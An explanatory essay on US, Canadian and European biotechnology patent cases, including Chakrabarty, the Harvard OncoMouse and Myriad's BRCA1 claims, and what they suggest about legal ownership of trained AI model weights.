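# What biotechnology patent law teaches about property rights in trained models

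## What does it mean to own an organism, a gene or a trained model?

Biotechnology patent law governs when a person or company can hold exclusive rights over a living thing, part of one, or a way of making or using it. Its modern form dates from 1980, when the US Supreme Court allowed patents on an engineered bacterium. Companies and universities went on to patent genes and seeds, and courts later withdrew some of those rights. Trained AI models now raise many of the same questions. A model is a large file of numbers that its developer has often paid a great deal to produce. Developers, their rivals and the people who adapt models disagree about who may copy a model, alter it, or train another model on its outputs.

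Owning an organism, a gene or a trained model usually means controlling who can copy and use it, not just owning a physical object. A laboratory owns the flask of bacteria on its bench, and a company owns the disks on which it stores a model. It is much less clear whether either can stop a stranger from growing the same bacteria elsewhere or running the same model on another computer. Patent, copyright, trade secret and contract law can give some of that control. These laws differ between countries. In the United States, where many of the leading disputes arose, they work roughly as follows.

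### The four legal tools

A patent is a right, normally lasting 20 years from filing, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) stresses in its guidance for inventors that this is only a right to exclude. It doesn't give the holder permission to make the invention, so someone who patents an improved engine part may still need a licence from whoever holds the patent on the engine. In return, the inventor must publicly disclose how the invention works. USPTO training slides (2022) describe this exchange as a quid pro quo, in which the description must teach a person of ordinary skill in the field to make and use the invention without undue experimentation. The office publishes most applications about 18 months after filing. A US patent has no force abroad, but within the country it binds everyone, including someone who later invents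 the same thing independently.

Copyright arises automatically as soon as a human author puts an original work into lasting form. The U.S. Copyright Office's *What is Copyright?* lists computer programs among the works covered, along with novels and photographs. Copyright protects only a work's expression, not the idea or method behind it. A competitor may therefore watch what a program does and write new code that behaves the same way. This will generally not infringe, and the competitor will hold the copyright in the new code, according to *Developing and protecting AI systems*, a guide from the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO).

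A trade secret needs no application. Under the general test in WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, information qualifies if it is valuable because it is secret, if only a limited group knows it, and if the holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, such as access controls and confidentiality agreements. Protection can last indefinitely, as with the formula for Coca-Cola. But it applies only against people who obtained or used the information improperly, such as a spy, an employee who breaks a promise to keep it secret, or a buyer who knew, or was grossly negligent in not knowing, that the information came from one of them. A competitor may freely use a secret it finds by taking apart a product it has bought, and can even patent the same invention if it reaches it through its own research.

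A contract can cover almost anything, but with few exceptions it binds only the people who agreed to it. Laboratories use material transfer agreements to share biological samples on stated conditions, and AI companies use licences and terms of service. If a recipient breaks the agreement by giving the sample or model file to a third person, the owner can sue the recipient but needs some other right to sue the third person.

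| | Patent | Copyright | Trade secret | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Inventions: processes, machines, manufactured articles, compositions of matter | Original human expression, including program code | Valuable information that the holder keeps secret | Whatever the parties agree |
| Does it require disclosure? | Yes, a full published description | No | No; publication destroys it | No |
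| When does it end? | Normally 20 years from filing | 70 years after the author's death; for work made for an employer, 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever is shorter | When the information becomes public | When its terms say so |
| Does it bind people who never agreed to it? | Yes | Yes | Only those who acquire, use or disclose the secret improperly | Generally no |
| Does it stop someone who reaches the same result independently? | Yes | No | No | Only a party who promised not to |

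An inventor often has to choose between a patent and secrecy, because publication ends the secrecy of whatever the patent describes. WIPO suggests secrecy for inventions that the holder can hide for more than 20 years and that others are unlikely to discover by legitimate means. Many firms combine the two, for example by patenting a machine but keeping the best way to run it secret.

### What a patent claim covers

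A patent document describes the invention at length, but the holder's rights depend on its claims, a set of numbered sentences that each define something others may not make, use or sell. WIPO's *Patent Drafting Manual* compares a claim to the fence around a plot of land. In its example, a claim to "a cup with a handle" covers every such cup, whatever its material. A claim to a clay cup with a handle covers fewer cups, because a cup infringes only if it has every feature in the claim. Drafters therefore try to leave out unnecessary features. They also write narrow claims alongside broad ones. If someone finds an old metal cup with a handle, the broad claim fails because its subject is not new, but the narrow one may survive.

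A claim can cover a thing, a method of making it, or a use of it, and the type of claim determines what rivals can do without infringing. A claim to a thing covers anyone who makes, uses, sells or imports it, however it was made. A claim to a method covers anyone who carries out the steps, and usually anyone who sells their direct product, but a rival who makes an identical product by a different method does not infringe. A claim to a use covers one purpose, such as killing insects with a known chemical. The European Patent Office accepts claims worded as uses, but a US drafter has to reword them as methods, such as "a process of killing insects using substance X".

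The patent application in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980) contained 36 claims to one invention, an oil-degrading bacterium made by the microbiologist Ananda Chakrabarty. Some claims covered the process for producing the bacterium, and others covered a mixture of the bacterium with a carrier that floats on water, such as straw. The patent examiner accepted all of these but refused the claims to the bacterium itself, which were the ones before the Court. With only the accepted claims, General Electric, to which Chakrabarty had assigned the application, could not have stopped a rival who produced the same bacterium by another process and used it without a carrier.

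The dispute was about patent eligibility, which is whether a thing is of a kind that can be patented. US law excludes laws of nature, physical phenomena and abstract ideas. It also excludes products of nature, meaning things that exist without being made by humans. A newly discovered mineral is therefore ineligible, even if it is useful and was very hard to find. To be patented, an eligible invention must also be new, not obvious to someone skilled in the field, and adequately described in the application. A cup with a handle is eligible because it is a manufactured article, but it is no longer new. A cup with five handles might be new but still too obvious.

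Lawyers often refer to these tests by their section numbers in the US Patent Act: 101 for eligibility, 102 for novelty, 103 for non-obviousness and 112 for the description. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a legal guide with a US chapter by the law firm Sidley Austin, notes that AI inventions face the same requirements as any others.

Courts decide the tests separately, so a ruling that something is "patent eligible" does not settle whether a patent on it is valid. In *Chakrabarty*, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that novelty and non-obviousness were not before it. The description requirement had also been a problem for living things, because a new plant might differ from an old one only in colour or perfume, which is hard to describe in writing. In 1930 Congress relaxed the rule for plants to require only a description "as complete as is reasonably possible".

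### Genes, isolated DNA and plasmids

DNA is a long molecule built from four chemical units called nucleotides, which biologists write as A, C, G and T. A gene is a stretch of DNA that passes from parent to offspring and usually holds the information a cell needs to build a particular protein or part of one. Humans have roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins, according to *Gene*, a glossary entry from the US National Human Genome Research Institute.

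Isolated DNA is a segment that a scientist has separated from the rest of the chromosome. In *Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics* (2013), the Supreme Court explained this using BRCA1, a gene whose mutations greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. BRCA1 is about 80,000 nucleotides long and lies on a chromosome of about 80 million. Cutting it out breaks the chemical bonds at its two ends but doesn't change the order of its nucleotides. Laboratories have to isolate the gene to test a patient for mutations. They can also make a shorter version, called complementary DNA (cDNA), which leaves out the stretches that do not code for protein. The BRCA1 cDNA is about 5,500 nucleotides long.

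A plasmid is a small ring of DNA, found mostly in bacteria, that is separate from the chromosome and copies itself independently. It can also pass from one cell to another. These properties make plasmids useful for genetic engineering. NHGRI's *Plasmid* explains that when a scientist splices a gene into a plasmid, the plasmid copies that gene each time it copies itself. Chakrabarty worked with whole plasmids. Natural bacteria could each break down one component of crude oil, but when people spread a mixture of them on a spill, only some survived. Chakrabarty found a way to put four plasmids, each able to degrade a different component, into one bacterium that had no such ability of its own, and to keep them there stably.

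### Weights, and what developers do with them

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units that pass numbers from one layer to the next. The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, how the units connect and what calculation each unit performs. The weights are numbers that set the strength of each connection. Two models with the same architecture but different weights can behave quite differently. A person cannot interpret a single weight on its own.

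Training sets a model's weights. Developers run examples through the network, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. The first and largest stage, pre-training, repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes runs that take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

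The finished product is small by comparison. Take a model with seven billion weights and store each one in two bytes, a common format:

7,000,000,000 weights × 2 bytes = 14,000,000,000 bytes, or 14 gigabytes.

A model with seven billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. It fits on a cheap memory stick, and a connection of 100 megabits per second can transfer it in about 19 minutes. Such a model is small by current standards and costs far less to train than the leading systems, but larger models are also easy to copy. A trillion weights in the same format take up two terabytes, which fits on one portable drive. Copying a model that large costs almost nothing, even though running it takes expensive hardware.

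Developers rarely leave a model unchanged after pre-training. Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's weights or adds a small set of new ones. A medical company might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of radiological images, using much less computing power than the original training took. The result is a derivative model, a term that also covers models made by merging or compressing existing weights.

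In distillation, a developer sends questions to one model (the "teacher"), collects the answers, and trains another (the "student") to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need to see the teacher's weights, so a customer with ordinary paid access can attempt it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one, though the students had already been pre-trained.

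In practice, a developer's control over a model depends on who can access its weights. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls and lets customers send requests through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence says about permitted uses. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, describes weights as capturing what a model has learned, so whoever holds them can reuse or adapt the model. They can also host it privately and pass it on without the developer finding out. For this reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats open-weight release as irreversible.

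### Why the comparison is plausible

Engineered organisms, genes and trained models can all be expensive to find or make and cheap to copy. To find BRCA1, the company Myriad Genetics compared the chromosomes of relatives with a history of cancer and narrowed the search within a region of about eight million nucleotides, according to the opinion on FindLaw. Once the sequence was public, other laboratories could look for the gene with standard methods. A bacterium copies itself and its plasmids for the cost of the nutrients.

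The makers also do not fully understand what they have made. Chakrabarty combined existing plasmids with an existing cell, and did not have to design or explain the rest of the cell's chemistry. The developers of a neural network choose its architecture, data and training method, but the internal patterns the model relies on emerge during training rather than being written by hand.

The plainest difference between owning an organism and owning a trained model is the legal tool that owners chose. Inventors patented organisms, which required them to publish how to make the organisms and limited how long the right lasted. Developers mostly keep model weights secret. Chambers describes trade secret and contract as the primary protections for weights in the United States, and neither requires a developer to publish anything or sets a date after which everyone may use the weights.

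## How did engineered organisms become patentable?

Engineered organisms became patentable in the United States because the Supreme Court applied an old, broadly worded statute to them, not because Congress passed a new law. In 1972, Ananda Chakrabarty applied for a patent on an engineered oil-degrading bacterium, and the Court ruled in his favour, five to four, on June 16, 1980. Canada's highest court later interpreted almost the same statutory wording and reached the opposite conclusion, while European lawmakers added a moral test that the US Patent Act lacks.

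### How the Court read the statute

Before 1980, US law was unsettled on whether living things could be patented. In 1889 the patent office refused a claim to a fibre found in pine needles, reasoning that granting it would allow patents on the trees of the forest. Lawyers took this as a general rule that plants were products of nature. But the Supreme Court later noted that the office had given Louis Pasteur a patent on yeast free from disease germs in 1873, and had issued two patents with claims to living micro-organisms in 1967 and 1968.

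The examiner refused Chakrabarty's claims to the bacterium itself on the grounds that micro-organisms are products of nature and that living things are not eligible for patents. The patent office's appeal board dropped the first ground, because no natural bacterium of this type contains two or more of the plasmids in question, but kept the second. The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, a specialised court, then reversed the board, holding that it made no legal difference whether an invention was alive.

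That court had said the same in *In re Bergy*, a case about a purified culture of a natural micro-organism used to make an antibiotic. The Supreme Court agreed to hear both cases, but *Bergy* became moot, so the justices ruled only on an organism that a scientist had altered. They left open whether purifying a natural thing was enough to make it patentable, and that question arose again in the dispute over isolated genes.

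Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for the majority, treated the case as a question of what section 101 means. The section allows patents on "any new and useful process, machine, manufacture, or composition of matter". Earlier courts had defined a manufacture as an article made by giving materials new forms, qualities or properties, and a composition of matter as anything composed of two or more substances. Neither definition excludes living things. Burger also relied on the word "any" and on the law's history. Thomas Jefferson had drafted nearly the same list in 1793, and when Congress revised the law in 1952, its committees wrote that the law should cover "anything under the sun that is made by man".

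Products of nature still could not be patented, so Burger had to explain why the bacterium was not one. He compared it with the mixture of bacteria in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Funk Brothers Seed Co. v. Kalo Inoculant Co.* (1948). Those bacteria live on the roots of plants such as peas, beans and clover and help them take nitrogen from the air. Each of the six species is suited to its own group of plants, so a farmer growing clover, alfalfa and soybeans had to buy three products. Manufacturers had tried mixing the species, but the bacteria made one another less effective. An inventor named Bond found strains that did not have this effect on one another and patented mixtures of them.

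The Court held Bond's claims to the mixture invalid. Each species still infected the same plants and worked in its natural way, so Justice William Douglas saw the product as hardly more than an advance in packaging. Burger wrote that Chakrabarty's bacterium, by contrast, had "markedly different characteristics from any found in nature" and the potential to be useful.

Under this test, patentability depends on how far the result differs from what nature supplies, not on how much work the inventor did. Bond combined ordinary bacteria without changing them. Chakrabarty also started from natural parts, but his bacterium could break down several components of oil, which no natural bacterium could do.

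It is less clear how different "markedly different" has to be, a problem Justice Felix Frankfurter had seen in 1948. He agreed that Bond's patent was invalid but called terms such as "the work of nature" vague and malleable, because everything that happens could be described that way. He thought Bond's mixture did have a new property, since one package served several crops, and that multi-purpose tools and combined vaccines are new in the same sense.

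Frankfurter's own objection was that Bond had identified the strains only by their compatibility, so the patent would have covered every compatible mixture, including ones Bond had never found. That would be like letting the discoverer of one useful alloy patent the idea of alloying metals for that purpose. Justice Harold Burton, in dissent, thought such bacteria might be impossible to describe except by their effects, and that bacteriologists could find suitable strains with standard tests.

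The comparison with nature depends partly on what a judge chooses to compare. Bond lost because the Court looked at each species separately and found it unchanged. Had the Court looked at the mixture as a whole, as Frankfurter suggested, it would have found something new. Chakrabarty's case was easier because the parts were inside one living cell, which the Court treated as a single thing.

### The dissent, and the argument over plants

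Justice William Brennan, writing for the four dissenters, accepted that Chakrabarty could patent the processes for making and using the bacterium. The dispute was over a monopoly on the organism itself, however someone made or used it. Brennan thought Congress had already ruled out such a monopoly in two statutes on plants.

The Plant Patent Act of 1930 offered patents to people who developed new plant varieties and reproduced them asexually, for example by grafting. The Plant Variety Protection Act of 1970 created a separate certificate for new varieties that reproduce sexually, generally by seed, but expressly excluded bacteria.

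Brennan argued that if section 101 already covered living things, plant breeders could have used it, and neither the 1930 Act nor the 1970 Act would have been necessary. Burger replied that the 1930 Act had dealt with two specific obstacles: the belief that even artificially bred plants were products of nature, and the difficulty of describing a new plant in writing. He said the 1970 Act came later because people had only recently accepted that new varieties could breed true from seed. Brennan countered that an Act meant only to relax the description rule would have had no reason to single out asexual reproduction. He also pointed out that the Senate committee that handled the 1970 Act had written that no protection was available for plants that reproduce sexually.

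Brennan then took the exclusion of bacteria as evidence that Congress had considered bacteria and decided not to protect them. Burger suggested that Congress might instead have been following a 1940 ruling that bacteria are not plants, or might have known that the patent office was already issuing patents on bacteria. The legislative record contains no reason for the exclusion, and Brennan objected that this did not give the Court "license to invent reasons".

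Even if the two Acts did not settle the matter, Brennan would have refused the patent because the law was uncertain. In *Parker v. Flook* (1978), a case about a method of calculation, the Court had urged caution before extending patents into areas that Congress had not foreseen. Brennan thought caution even more necessary where Congress had considered an area without resolving it.

Burger reasoned that a rule against unforeseen inventions would defeat the purpose of patent law, because the most valuable inventions are often ones that no legislator could have predicted, such as the telephone or the laser. If Congress disliked the result, it could exclude engineered organisms, just as it had excluded inventions useful only in atomic weapons. The majority also left the hazards of genetic research to Congress and the executive.

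Brennan seems to have made the stronger argument about history. Burger never really explained why Congress would write such narrow limits into Acts that, on the majority's reading, breeders hardly needed. The exclusion of bacteria is weaker evidence for Brennan's view, though, because the 1970 Act excluded first-generation hybrids in the same parenthesis, and leaving something out of a special scheme for plants does not show that general patent law excludes it too. The text favoured Chakrabarty and much of the history favoured the government, so the outcome depended in large part on which side should win when Congress has been unclear.

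Brennan's argument also failed for plants, and by a wider margin, although it should have been strongest there because Congress had written two statutes specifically for them. The patent office had been granting ordinary patents on plants since 1985, when its appeal board relied on *Chakrabarty* in *Ex parte Hibberd*, according to a case note from UPOV (2001), the international union for plant variety protection. In a dispute with the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred over patented corn, the seed dealer J.E.M. Ag Supply argued that those two statutes were the only routes to federal rights over plants.

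The U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to two against the dealer in *J. E. M. Ag Supply, Inc. v. Pioneer Hi-Bred International, Inc.* (2001). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that nothing in either Act prevented ordinary patents on plants. *J.E.M AG Supply, Inc. v. Pioneer Hi-Bred*, a case summary by the biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO, adds that the Court gave weight to the fact that Congress had not changed the patent rules for plants despite ample opportunity. BIO had made this argument in its brief.

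The Congressional Research Service's *Plants, Patents, and Seed Innovation in the Agricultural Industry* describes the result as three overlapping sets of rights. The differences matter to breeders because an ordinary patent lacks the 1970 Act's exemptions for research and for farmers who save seed. In 1980 the justices had disagreed about what Congress meant by old statutes, but by 2001 the patent office had been granting ordinary patents on plants for 16 years, and the Court treated Congress's failure to object as a reason to keep them.

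### The Harvard mouse in the United States and Canada

In the 1980s, Philip Leder and Timothy Stewart at Harvard developed a mouse that was unusually likely to get cancer. They injected a cancer-promoting gene, called an oncogene, into fertilised mouse eggs at about the one-cell stage, implanted the eggs in a female, and tested the offspring for the gene. When a mouse that carried the gene mated with an ordinary mouse, half of their offspring had it in every cell, which made those offspring useful for studying what causes cancer. Harvard sought patents on both the method and the animals, and its Canadian claims covered all non-human mammals.

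The United States granted a patent on the OncoMouse in 1988, as The Scientist's *EPO restricts OncoMouse patent* recounts. The patent office needed no new Supreme Court ruling, because *Chakrabarty* had already made human intervention the dividing line between patentable and unpatentable organisms. The US Patent Act also has no clause on morality or animal suffering that would have required the office to treat a mouse differently from a bacterium.

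In Canada, the patent examiner accepted Harvard's claims to the method but refused its claims to the animals. Harvard lost at trial and then won in the Federal Court of Appeal, which held in 2000 that the mouse was a new and useful composition of matter. The judges reasoned that the mouse resulted from both human ingenuity and the laws of nature, and that this was enough to make it patentable.

The Supreme Court of Canada reversed that decision by five votes to four in *Harvard College v. Canada (Commissioner of Patents)* (2002). Canada's Patent Act protects an "art, process, machine, manufacture or composition of matter", which is very close to the American list. But Justice Michel Bastarache and the rest of the majority read the words more narrowly. Because machines and manufactures are ordinarily lifeless, they gave "composition of matter" a similar meaning. They accepted that an injected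 egg might count as a mixture of ingredients, but said that no person combines ingredients to make the body of a mouse. They also thought "matter" described only one aspect of an animal.

The Canadian majority also had practical objections. Patents on higher life forms would raise questions that the Act gave no means of answering, including whether and how to exclude human beings. To exclude them, a court would have to decide what is human and which parts of human life to exclude. Parliament had passed a special Plant Breeders' Rights Act, which the majority took as a sign that animals might need their own legislation too. Brennan had lost with a similar argument in the United States.

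Naiberg and Roy, a law firm partner and a trainee who commented on the ruling, noted that the process and the fertilised egg remained patentable despite the refusal. But a laboratory that already has a suitable mouse can breed more by ordinary mating, without repeating the injection, so the animal claims were an important loss for Harvard. The law firm Smart & Biggar observed in *Supreme Court of Canada finds higher life forms unpatentable* that the decision set Canada apart from the United States, Europe and Japan, and that only Parliament could now change the rule.

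Both high courts said it was not their job to decide whether patents on living things were a good idea. The American majority allowed a patent on an engineered organism and invited Congress to exclude such organisms, while the Canadian majority refused one and invited Parliament to include them. These rulings determined what inventors could own in each country unless the legislature acted.

### Europe's moral test

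The European Patent Office works under the European Patent Convention, a treaty that has always contained limits US law lacks. It excludes from patenting "animal varieties" and inventions whose use would be contrary to morality or "ordre public" (the basic principles of public order). Harvard's application, filed in June 1985, raised questions under both exclusions.

The European Patent Office's *Transgenic animals/HARVARD* (2004) describes how the office came to patent animals engineered to carry a cancer gene. Examiners first refused the application under the rule against patenting animal varieties, and also because the claims covered far more than mice, the only animals in the examples. They did not think patent law was suited to the moral questions. In 1990 an appeal board sent the case back, holding that the European Patent Convention excluded only certain categories of animals and that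 inserting a cancer gene gave compelling reasons to consider morality. The office granted a patent on non-human mammals in 1992. Seventeen oppositions followed, many from animal-welfare groups, churches and Green politicians.

While those oppositions were pending, the European Union adopted Directive 98/44/EC, its law on biotechnology patents. The debate, which Gitter (2001) called raucous in *Led Astray by the Moral Compass*, took nearly ten years, and the European Parliament rejected one version. The Directive was mainly meant to encourage investment by making protection more consistent across the member states. It allows a patent even on a gene identical to the natural one if someone has isolated it or produced it by a technical process and the patent application discloses an industrial use for the sequence.

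It also sets limits. The human body is not patentable at any stage of its development, and Article 6, in the chapter called *Patentability*, excludes inventions whose commercial use would be contrary to ordre public or morality. A use is not immoral merely because some law prohibits it. The article then names four exclusions:

- processes for cloning human beings;
- processes for changing the human germ line, meaning changes that a person's children could inherit;
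- industrial or commercial uses of human embryos;
- genetic modification of animals that is likely to make them suffer without substantial medical benefit to people or animals, together with the resulting animals.

The European Patent Office is not an EU body, but it put the same exclusions into its own rules and applied them to pending cases. The fourth exclusion was the relevant one for Harvard's patent. The office had narrowed the patent from mammals to rodents after a hearing in 2001, and in July 2004 an appeal board narrowed it further to mice.

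The board asked whether the animals were likely to suffer, whether a substantial medical benefit was likely, and whether the suffering and the benefit involved the same kinds of animals. The claims to mice passed, but the claims to rodents did not, as xepc.eu's *CLR I B 2.2.2.A Difference from test under Rule 28(d) EPC*, a digest of the office's case law, explains. The patent made suffering likely for all rodents, including squirrels and beavers, but did not make a medical benefit likely for all of them. A claim could therefore fail the moral test because it was too broad.

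The mouse claims also had to pass the broader test from 1990, which allows the office to consider environmental risks, non-animal alternatives, and non-medical benefits. The board required evidence for every moral argument. It gave opinion polls very little weight and found no single definition of morality accepted as a standard in European culture.

Under the rule on animal varieties, a claim to one variety fails, but a claim that covers many can succeed, so applicants have a reason to write broad claims. The rule is also hard to apply because the treaty's three language versions use words for different levels of classification. The German version uses *Tierarten*, which means species. The board acknowledged that a strict reading would make the result depend on the language of the case, which it called absurd.

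European law thus allowed objections that the US Patent Act did not, but the process was very slow. Harvard's patent would last 20 years from June 1985, and less than a year of that term remained when the board settled the patent's scope. A refusal on moral grounds would only have removed Harvard's right to exclude others. Anyone could still have made the animals unless another law prevented it.

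### What legislatures did afterwards

In section 33 of the America Invents Act of 2011, Congress barred patents on claims "directed to or encompassing a human organism". It had imposed a similar bar since 2004 through conditions on the patent office's funding. The Act does not define "human organism", so courts are left to decide some of the boundary questions that the Canadian majority had wanted to avoid.

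In the United States, the Court allowed patents on engineered organisms under a broad statute that did not mention them. It left any limits to Congress, which set few and took decades to enact the main one. Broad wording did not lead to the same result in Canada. Neither legislature overturned its court's decision, so in both countries the rule chosen by a narrow majority of judges lasted.

Two countries are not much evidence, and a legislature may do nothing because it is content with the result. Still, change is harder once the patent office has granted rights, because their holders have invested money and have a reason to defend them, as BIO did in the dispute over corn.

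No intellectual property statute names model weights. The American cases suggest that this omission would not by itself prevent ownership, because a court would first ask whether weights fit the general words already in the law. But the court could reach a different result than in *Chakrabarty*. Weights are clearly not a product of nature, so the exclusion that threatened the bacterium patent poses little risk. The exclusion for abstract ideas is a more serious problem, because weights are numbers that a computer uses in calculations. In *Chakrabarty*, Burger repeated the rule from *Flook* that an improved method of calculation is not eligible for a patent, even when the inventor ties it to a specific use.

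It may also be some time before a court has to choose a rule. Chakrabarty's case reached the Supreme Court because he wanted a patent and the patent office refused. A developer that keeps its weights secret and sells access by contract does not need to apply to any office for a right. Company practice may therefore set the working rule, without a public argument like the one between Burger and Brennan.

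The plant cases suggest that any special law for model weights should state how it relates to existing rights. American judges allowed breeders to hold ordinary patents as well as the special plant rights, but Canadian judges treated a special plant law as a sign that the general patent law did not cover higher life forms. If a statute creates a short, limited right in weights without saying whether developers may also claim patents, copyright or trade secrets in the same model, courts could read it either way.

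## Why did isolated genes lose protection when laboratory-made DNA kept it?

Isolated genes lost protection in the United States because the Supreme Court decided that separating a gene from its chromosome does not make it a new thing (*Association for Molecular Pathology v. Myriad Genetics*, 2013). Complementary DNA (cDNA), which a laboratory makes without the gene's non-coding stretches, stayed eligible for patents because nature does not normally produce it. All nine justices agreed. *Chakrabarty* had not settled whether purifying something natural was enough for a patent, and the patent office had granted patents on DNA for about three decades before *Myriad*.

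### What Myriad claimed

Myriad Genetics found the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes. The average American woman has a 12 to 13 per cent risk of breast cancer, but certain mutations in these genes raise it to between 50 and 80 per cent. Myriad patented the genes and used the patents to stop other laboratories from testing for mutations. Every test involves isolating the gene, so a patent on the isolated gene covers every test, whoever designed it.

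Harry Ostrer, a researcher at New York University, had been sending patients' samples to a University of Pennsylvania laboratory that stopped testing after a letter from Myriad. He sued along with patients, other doctors and advocacy groups. They disputed nine claims to DNA molecules. The opinion, reproduced in WIPO's collection of judgments, treats four of them as representative. The four claims refer to the BRCA1 protein, a chain of 1,863 amino acids, each of which takes three nucleotides to encode.

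| Claim | What it covered | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Isolated DNA that codes for the BRCA1 protein | Ineligible |
| 2 | The DNA of claim 1 when it has the cDNA sequence | Eligible |
| 5 | Isolated DNA with at least 15 nucleotides of the DNA of claim 1 | Ineligible |
| 6 | Isolated DNA with at least 15 nucleotides of the cDNA of claim 2 | Doubtful, because a short strand of cDNA can be identical to natural DNA |

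Claim 5 was much broader than it looks. The coding part of BRCA1 is about 5,500 nucleotides long, and a stretch of 15 can begin at any of them except the last 14:

5,500 − 15 + 1 = 5,486 stretches.

Each position in a stretch can hold any of four nucleotides, so the number of possible stretches is:

4¹⁵ = 1,073,741,824, or about 1.07 billion.

The human genome is about three billion nucleotides long. If their order were random, a given stretch would occur about 2.8 times on one strand (3 billion ÷ 1.07 billion). All 5,486 stretches together would have about 15,000 chance matches, almost all in DNA unrelated to BRCA1.

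In *Metastasizing patent claims on BRCA1* (2010), Thomas Kepler, Colin Crossman and Robert Cook-Deegan searched chromosome 1, which doesn't contain BRCA1, and found over 300,000 stretches that fell under claim 5. The calculation above predicts only about 1,280 for a chromosome of some 250 million nucleotides.

Most of the gap probably comes from the wording of claim 1, on which claim 5 depends. Claim 1 covers any DNA that codes for the protein. There are 61 three-letter codes for 20 amino acids, or about three for each. A stretch of 15 nucleotides spans about five amino acids, so roughly 3⁵ = 243 different sequences can code for the same stretch of protein. Multiplying 1,280 by 243 gives about 310,000, close to the actual count.

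The same researchers found at least one of these stretches in 80 per cent of the cDNA and messenger RNA sequences that scientists had deposited in GenBank, a public database, before Myriad applied for its patent. Claim 5 might therefore have failed for lack of novelty even if isolated genes had remained eligible.

### Three views in the appeals court

A trial judge in New York held all nine claims invalid in 2010, including those covering cDNA. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, reversed that decision, and the Supreme Court then told it to reconsider in light of a new ruling on medical tests, *Mayo v. Prometheus*. In 2012 the Federal Circuit again upheld the claims. All three judges thought cDNA was eligible for patents, but they gave three different answers on isolated DNA.

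Judge Alan Lourie treated the question as one of chemistry. Breaking the bonds at the ends of the gene produces a smaller molecule that does not exist in the body. Lourie thought this was enough to make the isolated gene patentable, even though it still carries the same information, because genes are materials and patent law covers materials.

Judge Kimberly Moore did not think breaking chemical bonds was enough to make a whole gene patentable. She voted to uphold the claims partly because the patent office had long granted such patents and their holders had relied on them. She said she might have decided differently "on a blank canvas".

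Judge Bryson dissented on isolated DNA. He wrote that there was "no magic to a chemical bond" and that the important feature was the order of the nucleotides, which was the same as in the body. He gave the patent office's practice no weight because the office has no power to make substantive rules about what is patentable.

### What the Supreme Court held

Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion largely agreed with Bryson's. Myriad had found an important gene but had not created or altered its information, and Thomas wrote that separating the gene from its surroundings "is not an act of invention". He compared the case with *Funk Brothers*, in which the inventor had combined useful bacteria without changing them. Myriad also cited its years of work, but Thomas replied that effort alone does not make a discovery eligible for a patent.

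His answer to Lourie's chemical argument relied on how Myriad had written its claims. If the invention were one particular molecule, a rival could arguably avoid the claims to the whole gene by isolating BRCA1 with one extra pair of nucleotides attached, because the rival's molecule would be chemically different. Myriad would obviously have objected. Its claims were mainly about the information in the sequence, so it could not rescue them by pointing to a chemical difference that it never mentioned in them.

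Thomas explained that a cell first copies a gene into RNA and then cuts out the non-coding stretches. A technician can use the shortened RNA to build a matching DNA molecule, called cDNA. The cDNA has only the coding stretches, so it differs from the gene in the chromosome. Thomas concluded that the technician "unquestionably creates something new".

The Court did not rule on methods of handling genes, on new uses of knowledge about BRCA1 and BRCA2, or on DNA whose sequence someone has deliberately changed. It also did not decide whether cDNA would pass the other tests for a patent, such as non-obviousness. cDNA might fail that test because making it from RNA was already a well-known technique.

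### Is the line at cDNA arbitrary?

Ostrer and the other challengers argued that cDNA should lose protection too, because nature dictates its sequence. The cell removes stretches of the RNA before the technician copies what remains, so the technician does not choose what to leave out. Thomas accepted that this might be true, but held that the molecule was still new.

The objection has some force because the Court seems to have used two different standards. It rejected isolated DNA based on the information it carries, dismissing a change in the molecule. It then accepted cDNA based on the molecule, although cDNA carries the same instructions for making the protein. The Court would have rejected both if it had considered only information, and accepted both if it had considered only chemistry, as Lourie did.

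The best reply is that Thomas was comparing sequences. Isolated BRCA1 has the same nucleotides in the same order as the gene in the body, but its cDNA leaves out more than nine-tenths of them. The challengers had pointed out that a virus can occasionally copy RNA back into DNA and leave it in the genome. Thomas answered that they had not shown that this ever produced the BRCA1 cDNA, and that even if it had, a rare accident would not make a synthetic molecule unpatentable.

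The distinction also makes some practical sense, though the Court did not defend it this way. Park, Cook-Deegan and Rai point out in *Patenting and Licensing in Genomics* (2025) that a diagnostic test has to reproduce a patient's sequence exactly, whereas companies that use DNA to manufacture a protein usually modify it. Bacteria, for example, cannot remove the non-coding stretches of a human gene, so a company that wants them to make a human protein normally gives them cDNA. The ruling therefore freed the DNA that testing laboratories need most, while leaving drug makers something to patent.

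Most short strands of cDNA are identical to stretches of the natural gene. The coding sequence of BRCA1 comes in 22 pieces, so its cDNA has 21 joins. Of the 5,486 possible 15-nucleotide stretches in that cDNA, 14 cross each join, for a total of 294. The other 5,192 also occur in the natural gene. Thomas made an exception for such strands, and in December 2014 the Federal Circuit used it to reject Myriad's claims to primers, the short pieces of DNA that laboratories use to start copying a gene, because their sequences were natural even though the primers were synthetic.

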